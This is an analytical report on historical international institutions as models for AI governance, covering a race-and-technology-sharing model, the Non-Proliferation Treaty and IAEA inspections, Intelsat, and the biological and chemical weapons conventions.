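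Eventually one discovery is a decisive breakthrough, called transformative AI. Each new discovery by the leading state has probability θ of being this breakthrough. The first state to reach it gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

Under the deal, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, the deal ends permanently and both sides do whatever they would have done without it, which is usually to race. The leader gives up half the value of whatever it shares, but it is certain to reach the breakthrough first and suffers no accidents caused by the laggard. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

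Whether both accept depends on the gap. In one of their worked examples, with α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears under four conditions:

- Discoveries come often enough.
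- Ordinary advances have a middling value. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, no deal works at any gap.
- Any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough.
- The stakes of the breakthrough, τ + κ, are high.

Higher stakes make the leader more willing to share. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4 in the same example, the leader has too little to fear from a race and won't share at any gap.

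Paying a laggard to stay out of a race may fail where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader pays, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and would quit just before that point, so the leader would stop paying slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. A technology-sharing deal can also survive in some cases when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Stafford and Trager test these two problems only separately.

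They think the NPT is an example of the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others joined because they were not too close to one. This explanation is plausible, but they don't measure how close each country was, so it could fit almost any pattern of joining.

A bigger limitation is that the leader in the model shares its discoveries but accepts no other restraint. It continues its research until it reaches the breakthrough, just as the five nuclear powers continued building weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research might be better for humanity.

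### How many countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries with the technical ability to build a bomb.

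Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and some of the countries he counted might never have wanted a bomb. The difference between his number and today's nine nuclear-armed countries therefore does not measure what the treaty achieved. But that total has sometimes fallen. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil.

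India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. It could not stop them from building nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects only some of their nuclear plants. Countries that joined and then broke the treaty are a harder problem for it.

**Iraq** was a member and had regular inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors checked the material it had declared, while the government tried to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere, including in buildings near the ones they visited. The agency discovered the scale of this effort only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave it much wider powers. It then removed the material and destroyed the plants. In March 2003 it reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States still invaded.

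The agency's members responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report on more of their nuclear activities, including work that uses no nuclear material. They also let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and a government hiding nuclear work can refuse it. Fischer observes that governments tend to keep the agency at a distance while things are going well and give it more power after a failure.

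**North Korea** joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

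The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea was an unusually direct trade of civilian technology for restraint, and it stopped plutonium production at the main site for about eight years. But each side accused the other of breaking it, the reactors were years behind schedule, and North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment. The inspectors had done their job in 1992, but other governments found no response that would deter North Korea from pursuing the bomb.

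### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran is still a member of the treaty. Before June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Radio Farda reports that, by the agency's standard, Iran's stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

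On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. The Iranian news site Tabnak published the text of the agency's report on these events. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the Board voted to demand that Iran account for its uranium.

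A second war began on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. The agency lacks the information to tell, and its report doesn't mean it has found a diversion. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has seen no sign that Iran is repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

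Iran, Russia and China argue that full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end, as Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. The Western governments are right about the rule, but Coe and Vaynman's model would predict Iran's objection. Two countries bombed sites that were under inspection, and even if they relied entirely on their own intelligence, other governments may now worry more about what inspectors could reveal.

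The dispute also blocked agreement at the treaty's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, as AP reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Russia blocked the previous one, in 2022, over its war in Ukraine. This time the apparent obstacle was wording on Iran that the United States insisted on, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

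Negotiators had already greatly weakened the text. Geo News reports that they removed any mention of North Korea's programme, as well as a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, the last one limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each of the last three review conference failures on a single regional issue and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Both explanations can be true, but Goodman's remedy would not help with Article VI, the disarmament article, on which the five have made the least progress. The treaty remains in force without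 an agreed document, but the other members have less reason to believe that the five will ever meet their obligations under it.

### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the main objection to this approach while the agency was still a proposal. He told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that it would spread weapons-grade material around the world. An American official later recalled having to tell Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the material from spreading, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

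India seemed to prove Molotov right in 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use both peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

Statistical work supports the same conclusion. Stafford and Trager cite the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. But some of this link may exist because governments that already want a bomb have a good reason to ask for a reactor. Another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, emphasises sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Nicholas Miller has argued that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to bombs, partly because they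 attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

Fuhrmann's study also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. That could be because countries with no interest in a bomb were the first to join. Rebecca Davis Gibbons offers a different defence, which Stafford and Trager adopt. After India's test, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. This made civilian technology a club good and persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

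India had received its reactor in the 1950s on little more than a promise, so its nuclear test is mainly evidence against giving help without inspection. Some danger remains even with inspection, because a country can learn a lot from an inspected reactor and then leave the treaty. American officials knew in 1956 that promoting nuclear energy conflicted with controlling it. They went ahead because they expected the technology to spread anyway, through suppliers who cared less about the risk.

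In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export restrictions. India can now import reactors and fuel without having joined the treaty or given up its weapons. Every country that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons can see that India eventually got much the same benefit.

### Protection and pressure from the superpowers

Fischer, who spent his career at the agency, thought that whether a country built a bomb depended on how it saw its own security, not on export controls. Several of the countries most able to build one in the 1960s, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, were under American military protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to abandon work that could have given them plutonium. These countries had much more at stake in their alliances than in technical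 assistance from the agency.

Civilian technology still mattered because it could be withheld. The United States pressured South Korea partly by threatening its financing for a power reactor. And if the superpowers could have imposed the treaty by pressure alone, they would not have needed to add the articles on sharing technology and disarmament that their own draft left out. Most likely, the exchange made the treaty acceptable to many governments, while protection and pressure did more to restrain the few that could have built a bomb soon.

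The superpowers agreed on non-proliferation fairly easily because they were mostly limiting other countries and did not have to give up their own weapons. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that powerful states like non-proliferation regimes. The combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. An "IAEA for AI" that copied this arrangement would leave the leading AI powers largely uninspected.

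## Intelsat, a shared project that restricted its members

Intelsat ran the first global communications satellite system. Members that wanted separate international satellites for telephone calls or television first had to consult the other members, so that the others could judge whether the new system would harm the shared one. This rule applied to every member, including the United States, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the nuclear weapons it denied to everyone else. The rule is probably the closest that a working shared project has come to an exclusivity clause.

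### How the United States and its allies set it up

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that would work with other countries to build a global satellite system. A case study by Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, describes the American motives (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a worldwide system would win it prestige and influence in poorer countries. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve those countries.

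Comsat at first wanted to own all the satellites and lease channels to foreign governments. Hadar's law thesis, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (1991), recounts that European governments refused to give Comsat that monopoly. They negotiated as a bloc and asked for an organisation in which each member had one vote. The United States rejected equal votes but agreed to share ownership with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. These governments concluded interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law on Comsat.

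Each member paid a share of the estimated $200 million cost, based on forecasts of its international telephone traffic, and its votes matched its share. Calls between the American mainland and distant territories also counted, which raised the American share. The United States started with about 61 per cent. Forethought gives 60.1 per cent, but that figure conflicts with the rules it reports. New members could take up to 17 per cent, reducing the founders' shares in proportion, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. That reduction would leave 49.9 per cent from a starting share of 60.1 per cent, and 50.6 per cent from a starting share of 61 per cent.

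The United States therefore had a permanent veto, but it could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the three non-European allies could supply.

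Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical information. Their companies could also bid for contracts, although Hadar notes that Comsat managed the system and had enough control over purchasing to send almost all the work on the satellites to American firms.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements required members to renegotiate within a few years, and the permanent terms had to let every member help set policy. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then, so the Europeans could expect a better deal.

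Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### The permanent agreement

Intelsat had grown from 11 members to 83 by the time they negotiated its permanent terms, and most of the newcomers were developing countries. The terms took effect in February 1973 and appear in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

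| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shares follow forecasts of telephone traffic | Shares follow actual use of the satellites |
| American votes | About 61 per cent, and never below 50.5 | No more than 40 per cent on the Board, whatever the American share of use |
| Equal voting | None | One vote per country in a new Assembly |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat for up to six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
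| Separate systems | The preamble mentions a "single global" system | Members must consult before setting one up |

The United States had expected to lose control at this point. According to Forethought, the country cared most about the early choice between types of satellite, on which it had already got its way. Intelsat used satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator. They work with simpler ground stations than the lower satellites AT&T had planned to use, which suited both poorer countries and the American military.

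### The rule on separate systems

In the 1964 talks, the United States proposed an exclusivity clause that would have barred members from taking part in any other commercial satellite system, except to meet "unique governmental needs". The Europeans replied that they had no intention of joining another system and that the clause was unnecessary, and the United States withdrew it. Forethought says that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems, but Hadar, who quotes the rejected draft, finds no such ban in the operative text. I find Hadar's account more convincing. If it is right, Intelsat's early monopoly existed mainly because other members were unable to compete.

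When the issue returned in 1969, Japan argued that a total ban on regional systems might conflict with every country's freedom to use outer space, but that such systems should not compete with Intelsat. The resulting Article XIV of the permanent agreement allowed separate systems but required members to consult Intelsat before setting one up.

A domestic system only had to be technically compatible with Intelsat, so that the two systems' radio signals did not interfere. An international system for public services such as telephone calls and television also had to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and it could not hinder direct links between members through Intelsat's satellites. Intelsat had six months to give its opinion. The rule also covered the use of satellites owned by others, so Algeria had to consult Intelsat before it used a Soviet-led system. It did not cover satellites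 that a country used solely for national security.

Intelsat's findings were only recommendations, and Hadar finds no legal remedy against a member that ignored one. The Assembly could expel a country for breaking the agreement, but the agreement clearly required members only to consult Intelsat, not to follow its recommendations. In the lake example, households would have to ask the ferry's owners for an opinion before buying another motorboat.

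### What counted as economic harm

American negotiators at first wanted to rule out any economic harm, while many other countries wanted to rule out only "substantial" harm. The conference settled on "significant", a word New Zealand suggested and the agreement never defined.

The worry was that a member that moved calls to its own satellite would raise costs for the others, because a satellite costs almost the same to run however many calls it carries. Suppose five members each make a fifth of the calls. If one moves half its calls to its own satellite, Intelsat carries a tenth fewer calls and has to raise its price per call by about 11 per cent to cover the same cost. Because ownership follows use, the other four members must also increase their shares of the investment from 20 per cent each to about 22 per cent.

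Intelsat therefore estimated how much traffic a new system would divert and how that would affect its charges and the other members' investments. It expected Arabsat, a system for Arab countries, to divert about $9 million of its $3.3 billion in revenue between 1983 and 1989, and found no significant harm. It also found no significant harm in the American company PanAmSat's plan to serve Peru, which might have cost Intelsat up to 0.9 per cent of its revenue.

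The Astra television satellite was a more serious rival. In 1987 Intelsat's staff estimated that its use by Luxembourg and Britain could take 3.1 per cent of Intelsat's total revenue and more than a quarter of its television revenue. Adding the systems Intelsat had already cleared brought the possible loss to 6.7 per cent. An earlier study had suggested that combined losses below 5 to 10 per cent would be hard to call significant, and Astra went ahead.

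Politics also influenced the findings. In 1982 European countries asked to expand their regional system, and Intelsat's director general declined to support a finding that this would do no significant harm. Hadar reports that the Assembly approved the expansion anyway, under strong European pressure. In 1984 consultants Intelsat had hired to study the harm test said they could not suggest a definite threshold that would work in every case.

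Intelsat completed 388 consultations in the 1980s. By 1991 it had found significant economic harm only once, in the case of Orion, a private system that would link North America and Western Europe. The American and British governments, which had sponsored the request, disputed the finding. In 1990, the year after the finding, new guidelines normally exempted a system from the economic test if it stayed off the public telephone network and used no more than 30 transponders (a satellite's relay channels) for international service. Orion, which had planned to use 33, launched its first satellite in 1994.

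Intelsat was less lenient than one would think from its single refusal in 388 requests. Many of the requests concerned domestic systems, which faced no economic test, and others came from new users of a satellite that Intelsat had already considered. Applicants also made concessions before Intelsat answered. PanAmSat and Orion promised to stay off the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main business. But the American government also required this of private systems, so we can't tell how much of the concession was due to Intelsat's rule.

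Members did comply with Intelsat's technical conditions. Indonesia, for example, worked with Intelsat to keep its Palapa satellites from causing interference. This was in Indonesia's interest, because interference would have damaged its service too. In Barrett's scheme, avoiding interference is mostly a coordination problem, while protecting Intelsat's revenue required restraint from members.

### The Soviet Union, Europe and the launch of Symphonie

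The Soviet Union told the United States in June 1964 that it did not want to take part. It later objected that Intelsat bypassed the United Nations, sought profits and gave some countries more votes than others. It also had less to gain than Western Europe, because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. In 1971 it set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

Countries could get cheap international calls through Intelsat without joining it. Intelsat charged members and non-members the same rates, and the Soviet Union and other Eastern European countries used its satellites before they joined. Only members got votes, investment returns and technical information.

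Europeans inside Intelsat resented American control of its management and contracts. Their dependence on American rockets caused further trouble when France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie. They had planned to use a European rocket, but it failed. The United States agreed to launch the satellites only if France and West Germany used them for experiments, not commercial service. Intelsat's Board similarly ruled that experimental satellites did not need formal consultation but that any later commercial use would.

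Intelsat could only make recommendations, but the United States could refuse to launch a satellite. While the Americans were the only supplier of launches, this power made Intelsat's limit on its members much more effective, but it also gave Europe a reason to find another supplier. In 1973 European governments agreed to build the Ariane rocket. They had wanted their own launcher since the early 1960s, so the dispute over Symphonie strengthened an existing case for building one. Ariane first flew in 1979 and later launched the first satellites of PanAmSat, Astra and Europe's regional system, all of which competed with Intelsat.

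### Competition and privatisation

The United States also turned against the single system. The 1962 law on Comsat had allowed additional systems if the "national interest" required them. In 1984 President Reagan decided that they were needed, and American regulators began to authorise private international satellites the next year. By then the United States was promoting competition in telecommunications at home and had less control over Intelsat than it had in the 1960s.

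In the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone traffic to undersea fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because it had to charge everyone the same rate, it also cut them in poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged more. The end of the Cold War also made the United States less interested in using satellites to win friends abroad.

In 2001, members transferred the satellites to a private company, leaving a small intergovernmental body, ITSO. Its amended treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, gives increased competition as the reason for the transfer. ITSO still looks after countries that depend on the system, and it has a claim on the radio frequencies and orbital positions if the company gives them up or goes bankrupt, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article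 XIIcii* (2026). SES, the Luxembourg company that operates Astra, bought Intelsat in 2025.

### Why members accepted the limit

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, and Forethought considers it a proof of concept for building a strategically important technology together. It shows that governments can set up such a project quickly, even when one country dominates it, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept a demanding limit. In 1964 most members could not have built a rival system, so they gave up little by joining, and Intelsat let them build their own once they were able to.

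The commercial returns and the promise of renegotiation made American control easier to accept. But the permanent terms that followed gave more power to countries that wanted separate systems. A technology leader that expects its advantage to grow might not promise to renegotiate, and its partners would then have less reason to expect better terms later.

Intelsat also avoided the inspection problem because commercial satellites are hard to hide. A satellite's owner has to coordinate its radio frequencies with other countries and find customers with ground stations, so members could learn about a rival system without inspecting laboratories or military bases.

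The rule would probably not have held for a technology with much greater military value. Communications satellites were useful to armed forces, and the American Defense Department wanted to use the civilian system for unclassified messages. But governments kept their own military satellites outside the agreement, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Intelsat never had to persuade a member to give up anything the member considered vital to its defence.

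Forethought acknowledges that military uses would be more important for AI, but suggests that a similar project could still work among a few close allies, such as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would make it easier to share secrets but would exclude the most worrying rivals. The Soviet Union's absence did Intelsat little harm because Intersputnik was small and a second telephone system wasn't dangerous. But a second project building dangerous AI could be a threat even if it took little revenue from the first.

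Intelsat's test for rivals would be a poor model for a safety rule. Intelsat could approve one rival after another because each took only a few per cent of its income, but a single unsafe AI project might cause a catastrophe. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", in which members would ban all frontier training outside the project, a much stricter limit than the original Intelsat ever obtained.

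## The bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Governments that join the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests give up a weapon, or the means of testing one, indefinitely. This is a far greater commitment than that of Intelsat's members, who only had to consult one another before they built a rival satellite system. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent agency that inspects military sites and factories around the world. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, although governments have already built most of the network that would detect violations.

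### A biological ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. They may keep what they need for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes, so the same stock of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for the United Nations, lists 189 members. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

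Many governments thought they were giving up little by renouncing biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the weapons seemed to have little military use. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. A country with nuclear weapons already had a more dependable threat.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 while it was setting up a huge new secret weapons programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) traces the decision to start it largely to a scientist and a general. Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the country's leaders on science, wanted to catch up in genetics, which the state had suppressed for decades. In a story that may be apocryphal, he said that the party would never pay for ten new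 drugs but would fully support one new weapon. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme, but other officers thought biological weapons were ineffective and, for a nuclear power, unnecessary. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to expand the programme.

Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged this suspicion through a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a hidden programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a longer study by Leitenberg and Zilinskas.

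At its peak the Soviet programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to FAS's *Biological Weapons*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

The motives are partly guesswork, because the official papers are still secret and Zilinskas relied heavily on scientists who were not senior enough to see how the leadership made its decisions. But the case qualifies the idea that a ban on a weapon of little value needs little policing. The people who ran the Soviet programme benefited greatly from it, even if the weapons were of little use to the country.

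### The inspection protocol that failed

After learning about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, members tried to add inspections. Talks began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page draft. Each member would declare certain facilities open to misuse, inspectors would visit some of these at random, and any member could request an investigation of another member.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and said that no changes would fix it. The American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that inspections designed for chemistry do not work for biology (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”*, 2001). The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. An undeclared plant is suspicious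 in itself, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands.

Suppose a country has 5,000 such laboratories, declares 100 and receives five random visits a year. Inspectors would see one laboratory in a thousand each year, and a government hiding banned work would put it in one of the 4,900 laboratories it didn't have to declare. Mahley added that most visits would take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

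Visits could also reveal secrets. The United States had the largest biological defence programme, and its companies worried that inspectors could learn about their production methods. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate information. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought no level of access would be both useful and safe.

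Mahley's argument is strong against a system meant to prove that everyone is complying, but weaker against one meant to make cheating riskier, because inspectors investigating an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk would know where to look. Most of the other delegations seem to have thought the draft did enough.

*The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Western governments suspected Russia of continuing the Soviet programme. Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities of germs that a laboratory could hold without raising suspicion, which might have made some weapons work legal. It first proposed letting only the Security Council authorise investigations. A later Russian proposal would have excluded evidence from defectors.

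Developing countries wanted to turn Article X of the convention, which promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology, into a binding duty to provide aid. Under one of their proposals, inspectors would have made fewer random visits in years when many countries asked for technical help. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western countries coordinate their limits on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Mahley insisted that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

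Nobody can test Ward's claim about what would have happened, and his or her account of other governments' motives is often speculative. But the proposals complicate the case for mixed institutions. In these talks, the benefits that were supposed to make a ban easier to accept gave governments something else to argue about. Because every decision needed consensus, a government could hold up inspections until it got the aid or trade it wanted.

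### Four staff and an unfinished draft

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no agency. Its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has four staff, one more than before 2022, and mainly organises meetings, advises members and collects their annual reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks. As of September 2025, the most members to file a report in any one year was 113, according to the unit.

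Members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025) reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the proposal "brilliant", but that the Trump administration had taken no further action by early December. Fluegel adds that no expert expects AI to solve the problem by itself.

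The working group has since come close to agreeing on a report. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of August 2026, but no part binds them until they agree on the whole. The remaining disputes include export restrictions, the role of consensus and parts of the section on verification, where the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding". Russia and Iran have also raised objections in recent sessions. The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the outcome in 2027.

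Even if states agreed to the whole draft, it would not create inspectors. It would set up one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation and assistance, but leave verification to a further working group. This fits the argument that states agree to share more readily than they accept limits, although sharing has also caused disputes. In August the United States objected to letting donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, pay into the assistance fund.

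### How the chemical weapons agency works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that prohibiting agencies do not form. It has 193 members, more than any of the shared projects described so far, and its inspectors can enter any member state.

A country that joins must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, which the convention sorts into three lists:

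| List | Examples | Civilian uses | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very few, mainly research | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as making inks | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Many, such as making plastics | Exporters need a promise of peaceful use from the buyer's government |

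Inspectors visit some of the declared factories each year to check that the declarations are accurate. They made about 240 such visits a year before the Covid pandemic.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, and *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that it gets as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. To protect unrelated secrets, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose.

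In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if inspectors found nothing, it would have helped to clear the country it suspected and perhaps invited a similar demand in return. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but governments may have found it easier to accept because they expected others to use it rarely.

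### Why governments and companies accepted it

The main American chemical trade association helped negotiators design the chemical weapons treaty's inspections and later campaigned for ratification, although its members had reason to oppose a treaty that sent inspectors into their plants. The companies wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons and protect their sales. If the United States stayed out, countries that joined would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with it. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

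The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it, so no single government could hold it up. The US Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it was due to take effect with or without the United States.

The trade rules give members some benefits that non-members don't get, so the OPCW does not only prohibit. But these benefits were small for the many members with hardly any chemical industry. The ban also required little of most of these members, since only eight countries ever declared a stockpile. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) recommends agreements among many countries in cases like this, where compliance is a small burden and the risks are widespread.

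The superpowers had also come to value chemical weapons less. Zilinskas quotes the Soviet general Andrian Danilevich, who considered them a "secondary means of armed conflict" once nuclear weapons existed. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature.

Destruction took much longer than planned. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, 11 years after its final deadline under the convention. By then, according to the OPCW, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide. None of the shared projects described so far removed weapons on a similar scale. The declared stockpiles do not include the munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. *China urges Japan to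 accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them and may miss the next, in 2027.

### What inspectors could not stop in Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some weapons and carried out further attacks. In 2021 OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights. Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council, as Wasil recounts.

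Inspectors gained much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the new government helped them find a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors had been unable to enter. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria has regained its full rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

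For more than a decade, the OPCW could not find everything that Syria's government was hiding. But the chemicals Syria surrendered in 2013 and 2014 could not be used in later attacks. Egel and Vaynman also point out that Syria's violations did not lead many other countries to use chemical weapons in war.

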